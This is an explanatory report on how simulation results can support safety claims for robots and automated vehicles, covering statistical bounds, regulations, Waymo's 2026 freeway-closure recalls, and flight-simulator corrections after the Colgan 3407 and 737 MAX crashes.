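The method's warning sign for this is an imaginary account that grows when bets succeed. If the bets have no real advantage, the account has at most a 5% chance of ending at 20 times its starting value. But the account's growth doesn't measure the probability that the estimate beats the plain average.

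Mahboob and colleagues also compared their betting method with their own version of SureSim on a simulated humanoid. With 30 pairs and 20 extra simulated runs, SureSim did worse than the plain average. With 3,200 extra runs, it did about as well as the betting method. Comparing only accuracy is incomplete, because SureSim is mainly meant to provide reliable confidence intervals, which the betting method doesn't offer.

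### Control variates during training

Hemo, Sefi and colleagues (2026) apply the same subtraction to training in *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates*. They train policies using a network that estimates the future reward from each state and action. For every recorded real step, they reset the simulator to the same state, take the same action, and subtract a weighted version of the network's error in simulation from its error on the real step. They then add back the average of this weighted simulation error over many simulated steps, reweighted to match the states and actions that occur in reality.

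If the reweighting is exact, a wrong simulator makes the training updates noisier but doesn't bias them. In practice, a second network has to estimate the weights, and the simulator can return to a recorded state only if the robot measured that state fully.

The test of the method used one simulator in place of reality and another with different gravity. The method estimated rewards better than real data alone at every amount of data tested. Simply mixing real and simulated data worked best when real data were scarcest, but the method did better after about 2,000 real samples.

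The four methods ask for different things.

| Method | What it needs | What it provides | Effect of a poor simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| SureSim | Paired tests and extra simulated runs from the same distribution | An interval that is valid for any number of trials | A wider interval |
| Luo and colleagues' control variates | The same, plus an estimate of the best weight | An approximate interval, which can be too narrow when pairs are few | Little gain |
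| Betting | Independent real trials and a varied set of simulators | A single estimate with no interval | A pull toward the wrong value |
| Hemo and colleagues' control variates | Resets to real states, and weights for the simulated data | Less noisy training | Noisier updates |

SureSim's guarantee matters more than a slightly better weight for a report on how often a finished policy succeeds, especially with fewer than a hundred pairs.

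### What breaks the estimate

Small random mismatches in the starting positions lower the correlation, which makes the estimate less precise but leaves it right on average. Systematic mismatches are worse. If a technician tends to place objects near the middle of the table but the extra simulated runs use the whole table, the measured difference applies only to the middle.

The same thing happens on a larger scale when the real trials don't represent deployment. Suppose a robot will work on wet floors 30% of the time, but the engineers run all their paired tests on dry ones.

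| Floor | Share of deployment | Real success | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 70% | 90% | 95% |
| Wet | 30% | 60% | 85% |
| Overall | 100% | 81% | 92% |

In the dry tests, the simulator's estimate is 5 points too high, so the combined estimate is 92 − 5 = 87%, but the true rate is 81%. More dry tests would only narrow the interval around 87%. The engineers need pairs on both floors, weighted by each floor's share of deployment. Luo and colleagues warn that real test data often over-represent interesting or dangerous situations, which biases the estimate in a similar way unless engineers reweight the results.

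Changing the policy after the paired tests also invalidates the estimate of the simulator's error. Suppose the old policy succeeded in 90% of simulated runs and 82% of real ones, so the simulator was 8 points too high. After retraining, the policy exploits an error in the simulator and succeeds in 98% of simulated runs, but still in only 82% of real ones. An engineer who still subtracts 8 points will report a real success rate of 90%. Each new policy therefore needs its own paired tests on the real robot.

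A change to the simulator takes less work to deal with. The real results are still valid, so the engineers can rerun the simulated half of each pair in the new version, along with the extra runs. This doesn't work if they used those pairs to make the change, because fitting the simulator to the pairs pushes the measured difference toward zero, so the combined estimate becomes little more than the simulator's own average.

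## What the remaining gap means for a safety claim

Paired tests can show that a robot succeeds in about 82% of its trials. A safety claim is usually about a much rarer event, such as hitting a person. A claim for a delivery robot might read: "On dry indoor floors, at up to 5 metres per second, with software version 7, the robot hits a person in fewer than 1 in 100,000 trips." Engineers call the conditions in such a claim the operating domain. A claim without them means little, because the same robot may be safe on carpet and dangerous on ice.

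The claim puts a limit on $p$, the real failure rate per trip in that domain. To see how far a simulator can support it, engineers can split the rate by cause:

$$p = p_{\text{mod}} + p_{\text{unmod}}$$

Modelled failures, with rate $p_{\text{mod}}$, are those the simulator can produce. Unmodelled failures, with rate $p_{\text{unmod}}$, come from effects or situations that it lacks. A collision caused by the brake delay is unmodelled until engineers add the delay to the simulator, and modelled afterwards. The correction alone doesn't make the robot safer, but engineers can then address that collision through retraining and simulated tests.

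Suppose the robot completes a million simulated trips and 3,000 real ones, all without a failure. If the simulator is accurate for the effects it contains, the simulated trips bound $p_{\text{mod}}$ at about 3 in a million. The real trips bound $p_{\text{unmod}}$ only at about 1 in 1,000. The two bounds add up to 1.003 in 1,000, nearly all of it from the bound on unmodelled failures. Ten million simulated trips would reduce the total only to 1.0003 in 1,000.

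The real trips put an upper bound of about 1 in 1,000 on the total failure rate, because both modelled and unmodelled failures would have shown up in them. The simulated trips don't lower that bound. To support a claim of 1 in 100,000 without many more real trips, the engineers need some other reason to believe that unmodelled failures are rare.

### The zero-failure rule

Both limits come from the earlier formula for missing an intermittent failure, $(1-p)^n$, applied to $n$ independent trips. Setting it to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

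$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Supporting a claim of 1 in 100,000 therefore requires about 300,000 real trips without a failure. One failure raises the limit to about $4.7/n$.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, explain that 95% confidence in such a limit means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. People often misread this as a 95% probability that the robot is safe enough.

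The rule assumes that the trips are a random sample of the operating domain, that the robot stays the same throughout, and that someone notices every failure. For simulated trips, it also assumes that scenes occur as often as in reality and that the simulator reproduces every modelled failure that would happen in reality. If the simulator reproduced only half of them, the limit on $p_{\text{mod}}$ would double to 6 in a million.

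The easiest assumption to get wrong is that the tests are independent. Three thousand trips down the same corridor on the same afternoon may amount to only a few independent tests. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) found that even some doubt about independence eventually undermines confidence as failure-free tests accumulate. This is because engineers would also see an unbroken run of successes if each result mostly repeated the one before. A few failures can let confidence grow further, because they show that the results vary.

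### Failure types that nobody has seen

The zero-failure rule counts failures regardless of cause. Engineers with a longer record can also estimate how much of the robot's behaviour they have yet to discover. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

Suppose a robot has made 10,000 trips and had various failures, most of them harmless, such as stopping for no reason. The engineers sort the failures into types and find 12 types that occurred exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next trip shows a new type is

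$$\frac{f_1}{n} = \frac{12}{10{,}000} = 0.12\%$$

where $f_1$ is the number of types seen once. To see why, remove one trip at random from the log. Its failure is of a type that the other 9,999 trips don't contain only if it is one of the 12. The next trip should resemble a trip picked at random from the log, so it has about the same chance of a surprise.

The estimate is rough. If another five types occurred exactly twice, a common approximation gives a standard error of about 0.05 percentage points.

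Engineers can apply the same count to unmodelled failures by trying to reproduce each of the 12 types in the simulator. If they succeed with nine, the other three give an estimated chance of about 3 in 10,000 that the next trip shows a new type that the simulator can't produce. A count of three is small, so the true chance could easily be two or three times higher. But the estimate comes from real trips, and it would give a team reason to doubt a failure rate of 3 in a million before claiming it.

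Like the zero-failure rule, the method needs independent trips under unchanging conditions. It also requires engineers to fix how they sort failures into types before they count them. If they treat every small difference as a new type, every failure counts as unique and the estimate becomes the overall failure rate. If they group all collisions together, they may record no new types for years. As written, the formula also assumes at most one type of failure per trip.

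The estimate doesn't measure how bad the next new failure will be. Fixing the 12 types doesn't lower it either, because it concerns types engineers haven't seen. A retrained policy may fail in different ways, so engineers should restart the count after each correction round.

### Starting from what the engineers already believe

Three thousand trips without a failure should support a stronger safety claim if the engineers already had good reason to think the robot was safe. Bayesian inference allows for this through its prior, but nobody can honestly supply a whole distribution over the failure rate. An engineer may be 80% confident that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 but have no opinion on how the remaining 20% is distributed over higher rates.

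Lorenzo Strigini, Andrey Povyakalo, Peter Bishop and others developed conservative Bayesian inference for safety-critical software. The method requires only the partial statement. As Zhao and colleagues describe it, the calculation uses whichever prior gives the least confidence in the claim, out of all the priors that fit the statement.

Suppose the engineers have confidence $\theta$ that the rate is at most $\varepsilon$, and they want to claim that it is at most $p^*$, which is larger. After $n$ failure-free trips, the lowest possible confidence in the claim is

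$$C = \frac{\theta\,(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta\,(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)\,(1-p^*)^n}$$

Under the worst prior, every robot that fits the engineers' statement has a failure rate of $\varepsilon$, the highest the statement allows. Every other robot has a rate just above $p^*$, where an unsafe robot is hardest to tell from a safe one. The table shows how many failure-free trips are needed for 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000.

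| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000 | Failure-free trips needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,200 |
| 50% | 3,000 |
| 80% | 1,600 |
| 90% | 750 |

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that high prior confidence could reduce the testing needed for self-driving cars to a feasible amount. Low confidence increases the testing needed, sometimes beyond the number of trips the zero-failure rule requires.

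Simulated trips can help justify $\theta$. A million without a failure are a reason to believe that modelled failures are rarer than 1 in 100,000. But $\theta$ also has to account for the possibility that the simulator lacks something important, and more simulated trips don't make that less likely. The record of earlier versions that passed in simulation is a better guide to that possibility. If eight out of ten then ran long enough in service to show that unmodelled failures were rare, 80% is a defensible starting point for $\theta$, though ten versions is a small sample. The engineers shouldn't use the same real trips both to justify $\theta$ and as part of $n$.

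Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini apply this kind of reasoning to gradual deployment in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), using their method of confidence bootstrapping. They bound the chance of getting through a limited future period without a failure, rather than a lifetime failure rate. The fleet starts small, and each safe period supports a larger fleet.

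A simple case shows how the bound behaves. Let $P$ be the prior probability that the system has no fault that could cause the failure in question. After $n$ trips without one, the chance that the next $n$ will also be free of it is at least

$$\frac{2\sqrt{P}}{1+\sqrt{P}}$$

For $P = 0.5$, this is 83%. If the future period is only a tenth as long as the past one, the lowest possible chance rises to 97%, because a fault likely to show up in the near future would probably have shown up already.

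It may be reasonable to believe with 50% confidence that a small braking program has no such fault. That is harder to defend for a neural network, although a fault too rare to matter over the fleet's lifetime would have nearly the same effect as no fault. The method also can't justify the first few trips, when $n$ is close to zero, so those still need a safety driver, a low speed or some other protection.

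### What an update does to old evidence

Each correction round produces a new policy, so under a strict reading of the zero-failure rule, only trips with the final policy count. After ten rounds of 300 clean trips each, only the last 300 of the 3,000 trips qualify. They support an upper bound on the failure rate of about 1 in 100.

Discarding everything else seems wasteful if the update was small. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues extended the conservative method to cases where engineers have grounds to think that a change made the system safer. The simplest version takes one line. Suppose the engineers are 95% confident that the old version's failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000, and 90% confident that the new version is no worse than the old. Even if their two doubts never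 coincide, they can be at least

$$0.95 + 0.90 - 1 = 85\%$$

confident that the new version meets the same limit before it has made a single trip.

The 90% figure has to take account of the old version's trips, because the better the old version has proved, the harder it is for the new one to match. Simulation can help justify the figure by showing that the new version handles every recorded failure at least as well as the old one did. It can't rule out that retraining has introduced failures the simulator doesn't model, so the engineers still need new real-world trips.

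Moving the same software to new conditions causes a similar problem. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a car that drives the same roads in a new season, when some risky scenarios are more common. It compares how often each scenario occurs in the two seasons and uses conservative Bayesian inference to carry over some of the confidence gained in the first. As a simple example, if no scenario is more than five times as common in winter as in summer, and each is equally likely to cause a failure in either season, the winter failure rate is at most five times the summer rate. A summer limit of 1 in 1,000 then becomes a winter limit of 1 in 200. If ice never occurred in the summer data, the ratio is infinite and the summer trips give no limit for winter.

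### Adding the measured gap as a safety margin

Counting failures wastes much of the data, because a trip that nearly ended in a collision counts the same as one that went perfectly. Engineers can instead measure how far the simulator's predictions are from reality and require the policy to stay safe even with errors of that size.

Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, tried this on small wheeled robots and a four-legged one. They drove a robot to a random place, gave it a random command, and compared its next position and heading with the simulator's prediction. After $N$ such comparisons, they took the largest error as the margin. With confidence

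$$1 - (1-\epsilon)^N$$

at least a share $1-\epsilon$ of further comparisons will fall within it. This is the zero-failure rule again, with "an error larger than the margin" in place of a failure. For the wheeled robots, 600 comparisons gave a margin that should cover 99.5% of errors with 95% confidence, and a check against 2,400 comparisons supported this. For the four-legged robot, 100 comparisons gave 97% coverage.

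They then added a random error no larger than the margin to every simulated step and looked for a controller that still avoided the obstacles. From 300 simulated runs, they concluded that the chosen controllers would be safe in at least 99% of such runs, again with 95% confidence. On real hardware, the wheeled robots succeeded in all 40 further tests and the four-legged robot in all ten.

These results are encouraging, but ten successes alone are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, and 40 successes with a rate of up to 7%. The 99% figure is for the simulator with added errors, and applying it to the real robot requires further assumptions.

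The margin covers 99.5% of single steps, but a run can last 200 steps, so on average one step in such a run may exceed it, though this would not necessarily cause a crash. To reduce the chance of any step exceeding the margin to 1% per run, Akella and colleagues would have needed about 60,000 comparisons.

The pattern of the errors also matters. Random errors tend to cancel out, but a missing effect often pushes the same way every time, as the brake delay does. If nothing corrects them, 200 random errors along one direction typically add up to about eight times the maximum single error, while 200 errors of that maximum size, all pushing the same way, add up to 200 times the maximum. It would be sensible to test the policy against steady errors as well as random ones.

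The most serious limit is that the margin holds only for the conditions sampled. On the dry floor, at speeds up to 10 metres per second, the braking simulator with a friction of 0.404 is wrong by at most about 0.41 metres. With that margin added, it predicts that the robot needs at most 3.56 metres to stop from 5 metres per second, and the real distance is 3.55 metres. On a wet floor with a friction of 0.3, the robot needs 5.25 metres to stop from the same speed, about 1.7 metres more than the predicted limit.

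A tested policy's own actions can also take it outside the sampled conditions. For example, a controller that dodges obstacles may reach positions and speeds that random commands rarely produce. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) describes the gap with a function instead of a single number. This can allow a smaller margin where the simulator is good, but the function still depends on data from the conditions in which engineers use it.

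### What standards and regulators ask for

No major standard accepts simulated results without supporting evidence, but none sets a general figure for how accurate a simulator must be. They mostly require developers to justify their own figure.

- ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise although nothing has broken, such as a camera missing a pedestrian in low sun. It separates known hazardous scenarios from unknown ones and asks developers to show that the remaining risk from both is acceptable. Simulation is well suited to known scenarios. The unknown ones include most unmodelled failures.
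- UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, asks for a safety case, which is a structured argument linking each safety claim to evidence. A developer that relies on simulation has to argue that the simulator is good enough for that purpose, and to monitor the product in service for signs that the argument was wrong.
- NASA-STD-7009, NASA's standard for models and simulations, has a scale for rating credibility factors such as validation and the quality of the input data. Decision-makers see these ratings along with the results.

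*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, has the force of law and is more detailed. Manufacturers that use simulation must store every version of the simulator used for certification, document how they fitted its parameters, and identify the parameters that matter most. They must estimate the uncertainty in the inputs, the parameters and the structure of the model, work out its effect on the results, and add safety margins where necessary. The authority assesses the documents and may run physical tests. The outcome defines the "envelope" within which the manufacturer can use the simulator as evidence.

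Unmodelled effects are a problem for two of the requirements. The regulation suggests comparing different modelling approaches to estimate the uncertainty in the model's structure, but they can all omit the same effect. It also requires the validation scenarios to be sufficient for the simulator to perform the same way outside them, which no set of scenarios can guarantee.

A footnote gives an indicative target of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation. By the zero-failure rule, showing this from driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death. Under the EU's small-series scheme, manufacturers can register up to 1,500 vehicles of one type per year. Driving ten hours a day, 1,500 vehicles would need about five and a half years to cover those hours, with no significant software update in that time. Approval therefore has to rest partly on other evidence, including simulation. After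 approval, manufacturers must report every year and show that performance on the road is consistent with the earlier assessment, which tests the simulated results against real driving.

In March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) allowed unlimited production of vehicles with automated valet parking that operates at up to 30 kilometres per hour, and left the rules on simulation unchanged.

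A United Nations regulation on automated driving is also coming. The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted it in June 2026 for countries that approve vehicle types before sale, along with a parallel set of global rules that each country puts into effect through its own law. Both texts cover systems that do all the driving within their operating domain, including those that may ask a driver to take over (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). Manufacturers must show that their virtual testing tools are credible and that the vehicle drives at least as well as a competent human (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). According to session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

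The regulation, number 185, was not yet in force in early December 2026. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do. It can therefore take effect no earlier than the end of January 2027, although UN News had expected it to do so within about a month of the June vote. Officials are also drafting guidance on interpreting both texts, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) shows that it will cover the credibility of simulation.

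### Which claims hold up

The best argument for relying on simulation is that there is no practical alternative for rare, dangerous events. Suppose a child runs out in front of a car about once in 100,000 trips. Nobody can stage this with real children, and waiting for it to happen would take years. In a simulator, engineers can create 10,000 such events in a day. If the car hits the child in 20 of them, or 0.2%, the estimated rate is

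$$\frac{1}{100{,}000} \times 0.002 = 2 \text{ in } 100 \text{ million trips}$$

Ordinary driving, real or simulated, would take 50 million trips on average to produce one such collision. Testers can instead concentrate on rare events and then weight them by their real frequency, a method called importance sampling. Badithela and colleagues note that researchers have used it to assess a self-driving policy, but warn that the result can be biased because the real mix of situations is hard to model.

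But rarity also hides the simulator's errors. The car's logs might contain only 30 real cases of a child running out. Even if the car avoided all 30, the collision rate in such events could be as high as 9.5% under the zero-failure rule, nearly 50 times the simulated figure. The simulator may model the tyres, the brakes and the children wrongly in just those moments, and a million ordinary trips would not reveal the errors.

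Both arguments are right, and together they are a reason to test the rare event itself. On a closed track, engineers can send a dummy into the car's path 300 times. If the car avoids it every time, its collision rate in that event is at most about 1%, which corresponds to 1 in 10 million trips. This limit is five times the simulator's estimate, but it comes from tests with real brakes and tyres. It still depends on the dummy behaving like a child and on the engineers knowing how often children run out.

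| Claim | Does it hold up? |
|---|---|
| The policy fails in this situation | Yes, once a real test reproduces the failure |
| The new version no longer has this known failure | Yes, if the simulator reproduced the old failure and real tests confirm the repair |
| The policy fails in at most 1% of cases of this rare event | Yes, if enough track tests of that event support it |
| Modelled failures occur in at most 3 in a million trips | Only where fresh real data support the simulator |
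| The robot fails in at most 3 in a million trips | No, if the other evidence is 3,000 real trips |

A team that needs the last claim can narrow the operating domain. If the robot stays off wet floors, it avoids every failure that requires one, including those nobody has thought of, and the team doesn't have to simulate them. The robot must then detect wet floors reliably, which the team can test directly by wetting a floor. For the failures that remain, the team needs more real trips, beginning with a few slow robots and someone close enough to stop them.

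## Corrections made after failures in service: robotaxis and flight simulators

Service records can show whether a correction worked after the machine returned to service. The public files on robotaxis describe the cars' failures and repairs but hardly mention simulators. In aviation, regulators have written detailed rules for flight simulators after crashes in which pilots faced conditions that their training had left out or misrepresented.

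### Waymo's closed freeway lanes

In 2026, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly drove into freeway lanes that crews had closed for construction. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles and described the first 13 cases in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), published by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. A second recall in November covered 4,488 vehicles and 11 further cases (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

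| Date in 2026 | What happened | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six cases, cars passed ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving, then added measures for freeway closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving again, updated the software from 16 to 29 June, and began returning to freeways on 25 June |
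| 1 October to 6 November | Eight cases in closed lanes | Updated the software on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three cars entered lanes closed with cones | Stopped freeway rides in every market on 11 November |

New failures followed every correction. The first corrections dealt with closures like those in Phoenix, and the next failure involved cones in the Bay Area.

According to the June filing, the software failed to recognize the construction zone "and/or" gave too much priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway. These two failures require different simulated tests. Testing recognition requires realistic images of signs and cones, whereas engineers can test priorities by giving the planning software the cones' true positions. Waymo left the form's field for the cause of the defect blank.

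A simulator could in principle have shown either fault, because cones and signs involve no unknown physics and the *WorkIng* benchmark described earlier already simulates highway work zones. But the June filing doesn't mention simulation, so it is unknown whether Waymo's simulator lacked these layouts, made them too easy, or produced the failure before it happened on the road.

According to NHTSA's copy of the amended filing, Waymo's remedy includes software that recognizes freeway construction zones better, gives them more priority over other hazards, and slows the car when it may be in one. The software also responds better to emergency vehicles in those zones. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures and to let remote staff help a car that enters one.

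Waymo has not made public how it checked all this. In the version that NHTSA received on 17 June, Waymo promised an update once it had deployed a remedy. The update of 2 July added dates and a list of functions, but no test results. Waymo's statements to the press were no more specific. In May, a spokesperson told FOX Business (*Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*) that the company was working "to integrate recent technical learnings into our software". In June, the company said it had restricted freeway driving voluntarily while making improvements, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*.

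### Why the June remedy fell short

Nobody has publicly explained why the June remedy fell short, and the published facts fit several explanations. The November recall covers sixth-generation vehicles as well as the fifth-generation ones recalled in June, so some of the later failures may have occurred in vehicles outside the first recall. The new closures may also have looked different, or the update may have fixed the priorities but not the recognition of closures.

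The counts also don't show whether the remedy helped. The first 13 cases occurred within 38 days and the next 11 within 40, but Waymo hasn't published how many closures its cars encountered in either period. Five cases occurred on one day in April and seven on one day in May. If several cars encountered the same closure, there were fewer independent failures than cases.

The cases in the November recall begin 98 days after freeway service started to resume. Such a gap can make a software update look successful even if the fault remains. If the updated software still entered one in every 100 closures it met, it would have about a 37% chance of meeting 100 closures without entering any ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$).

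The correction of 6 November looks worse. It was meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), but three cars entered closed lanes three days later. It is unclear from the published accounts whether those cars already had the update.

The dates of the last cases are also uncertain. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) dated an entry by three cars to 5 November, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026), but the recall dates a three-car entry to 9 November. These could be two events, or one event that was misdated in one of the sources.

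On 6 November, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic. The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". A DMV spokesperson pointed out that the incidents came after the corrective actions taken after 18 May, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*. Waymo described them as "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

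Before its driverless cars can return to freeways, Waymo has to show that they reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Potter doesn't give a required number of tests or a timetable. Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel, and its permanent remedy was still in development in late November. Until that remedy is ready, Waymo is keeping driverless cars off freeways. This restriction narrows the operating domain, and it works even if a car can't recognize a cone and nobody knew about the closure in advance.

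Another Waymo recall followed a case in September 2025 in which a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* lists the affected software as versions released before 5 November 2025. A year later, NHTSA began investigating whether the repair had worked, because most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the fix was in place, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

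The other recall followed a collision in which the car had obeyed a police officer's hand signals, but then something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo finished that update on 6 November 2026, about two weeks before it filed the recall. It is too early to tell whether the repair will last.

### How road events enter Waymo's simulations

Waymo has published more about its simulators in general than about their role in any recall. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) describes how, after a safety driver took over from the software, engineers simulated what the car would have done without the takeover and how nearby road users would have responded. The paper reports 47 contacts with other road users or objects over 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix, of which 18 were real and 29 were simulated.

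This gives engineers failures to study without waiting for crashes. But more than 60% of the contacts in that record depend on how the simulated people behaved, and the takeover prevented anyone from seeing what the real people would have done.

A later account, Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), describes a loop that starts with a program called the Critic flagging poor driving on fully driverless trips. Waymo generates better alternatives to what the car did, trains the driving software on them, and tests the software in simulation, where the Critic checks whether the problem is fixed. Waymo then reviews the software for safety before releasing it.

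This loop corrects the driver, but the account gives much less detail on how Waymo corrects the simulator when a simulated drive differs from a real one. If the Critic or the simulator misjudges a row of cones, the same error could affect both the training and the check of the repair.

In February 2026, Waymo announced a learned simulator, the Waymo World Model, built on Google DeepMind's video-generating model Genie 3. It produces matching camera images and laser-scanner readings. Engineers can change the car's actions, the road layout and the other road users, or describe a change in words, such as different weather. The model can also turn ordinary dashcam video into a simulated scene. Waymo says the model stays realistic when the car leaves the recorded route, whereas scenes rebuilt only from recordings become less realistic.

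These abilities are well suited to simulating closed lanes, because engineers could take one real closure and vary its cones, signs and traffic. The announcement includes example videos but doesn't report how often the driving software behaves the same way in a generated scene as in the real one, which a paired test would measure.

The model's examples include a flooded residential street. Three months later, Waymo recalled its robotaxis over driving into floodwater. Rivers compares the remedy for that recall to the one for closed lanes, since both initially relied on keeping cars away from the hazard. The example doesn't show that Waymo had tested its cars in a simulated flood, or that generated water affects a car as real water does. The published accounts don't connect the model to either recall.

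### Teaching pilots to recover from a stall

Airline simulators train pilots, and an inaccurate one can mislead them much as it can mislead a software policy. In 2001, an American Airlines Airbus A300 crashed in New York after the first officer, reacting to another aircraft's wake, moved the rudder back and forth until the tail fin broke off. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, found that an earlier simulator exercise could have contributed. The exercise had briefly disabled the pilot's controls to create a steep roll. This could have given the first officer an exaggerated idea of wake turbulence and encouraged control movements that had a very different effect in flight.

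The crash of Colgan Air flight 3407 in February 2009 did more than any other to change stall training. The plane, a twin-engine turboprop, slowed too much on its approach to Buffalo, New York. A device shook the control column to warn of a stall, and the captain pulled the column back when the correct response was to push it forward. The crash killed all 49 people on board and one person on the ground.

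A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep. The airflow separates from the wing's upper surface and lift falls. Pushing the controls forward reduces the angle and lets the air flow smoothly again.

Simulators of the time could already reproduce the stall warning, and the captain made the critical mistake when that warning came on. But airlines mostly taught pilots to recover as soon as the warning began, in exercises the pilots were expecting, and federal rules didn't require simulators to be accurate in a full stall. The NTSB recommended changing both the training and the simulators.

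A 2013 Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule required airlines to train pilots in full stalls, and *Flight Simulation Training Device Qualification Standards for Extended Envelope and Adverse Weather Event Training Tasks* (2016) set the requirements for the simulators. The aerodynamic model must cover angles of attack up to at least 10 degrees beyond the stall. It must also include the effects that matter for the type of aircraft being simulated, such as weaker controls, shaking, a sudden roll to one side, and some variation from one stall to the next. Airlines had until March 2019 to bring existing simulators up to standard for this training.

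### Where the flight data ran out

Manufacturers stall new aircraft during certification and record the approach to the stall, the stall and the recovery. The FAA requires simulators to match such recordings. For example, the stall warning and the stall must each occur within 3 knots of the recorded speed.

Flight data become scarce at steeper angles, where an aircraft may roll or become hard to recover. Some aircraft also have a device that automatically pushes the control column forward, and test pilots have good reason not to fly far past the point where it acts. Where flight data are lacking, model builders use wind-tunnel measurements, calculations and knowledge of similar aircraft. NASA also flew a remotely controlled, 5.5% scale model of an airliner to study such conditions. If safety limits the flight data, the FAA accepts data from the manufacturer's engineering simulator for angles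 beyond the point where the device acts.

Even good recordings of real stalls are hard to use. Two stalls with nearly the same starting conditions can develop differently, so an accurate simulator could still fail to match a recording moment by moment. The 2016 rule therefore sets no strict numerical tolerances at angles of attack beyond the stall angle. Instead, the company responsible for the simulator must document its sources and the range over which the model is valid.

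An expert pilot must also fly the simulated stalls and confirm that they are suitable for training. The pilot must have personally flown an aircraft of the same type to a clear sign of a stall and back to stable flight. If that aircraft was a different version of the type, the pilot must use available documents to account for the differences.

Relying on pilots' judgment is reasonable where the flight data run out. An experienced pilot would notice if a simulated aircraft recovered from a stall while the pilot kept pulling back. But a pilot whose real stalls ended when the protection device acted has no direct experience of the next 10 degrees of angle of attack. Agreement between several such pilots doesn't make up for this, because their stalls all ended at about the same point.

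The simulator's stall model has to be good enough to teach pilots to recognize a stall and lower the nose. Predicting how much height a particular aircraft would lose in a deep stall is harder, and an expert's approval of the training exercise is weak evidence that the model can do it.

In the fifteen years after Colgan 3407, no US airline operating under the same federal rules lost another passenger flight to a stall. The simulator correction can explain little of this record, because ten of those years came before the deadline for full-stall training, and regulators had also changed the rules on pilots' experience and rest.

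### The 737 MAX trim wheel

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor led software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly by tilting the horizontal tail. On the second flight, operated by Ethiopian Airlines, the pilots stopped MCAS by switching off the electric motor that moves the tail. They then tried and failed to move the tail back with a hand-turned wheel.

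Air pressing on the tail makes the wheel harder to turn. With the tail and its control surfaces at the same angles, this load grows with the square of speed, so it is about 2.4 times as large at 340 knots as at 220 knots. A simulator can therefore be accurate about the force needed to turn the wheel in ordinary flight and badly wrong about it in a fast dive.

In May 2019, Boeing acknowledged that its 737 MAX simulator software couldn't reproduce some flight conditions and said it had corrected the software. *The New York Times* reported that the flaw concerned the force needed to turn the manual trim wheel. Engineers and pilots of older 737s knew this effect well, and physical simulators could have shown the problem if their software had included the full force. Boeing's statement didn't give the forces before and after the correction or compare the simulator with a real aircraft.

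The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020 and required pilots to train in a MAX simulator first, including on the hand-turned wheel. By then Boeing had changed MCAS to compare two sensors, act only once per event and leave the pilots enough control to overcome it. Pilots are now much less likely to need the wheel, so an absence of similar crashes can't show whether the corrected simulator trains them well.

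### Speed, outside review and public evidence

| | Waymo's closed lanes | Stall models | 737 MAX trim wheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | Driving software and operations | Simulators and pilot training | Simulator software, then aircraft software and training |
| Time to the first broad correction | 66 days from the first listed case to the June update | Seven years from the Colgan crash to the rule, ten to the deadline | About ten weeks from the second crash to Boeing's announcement |
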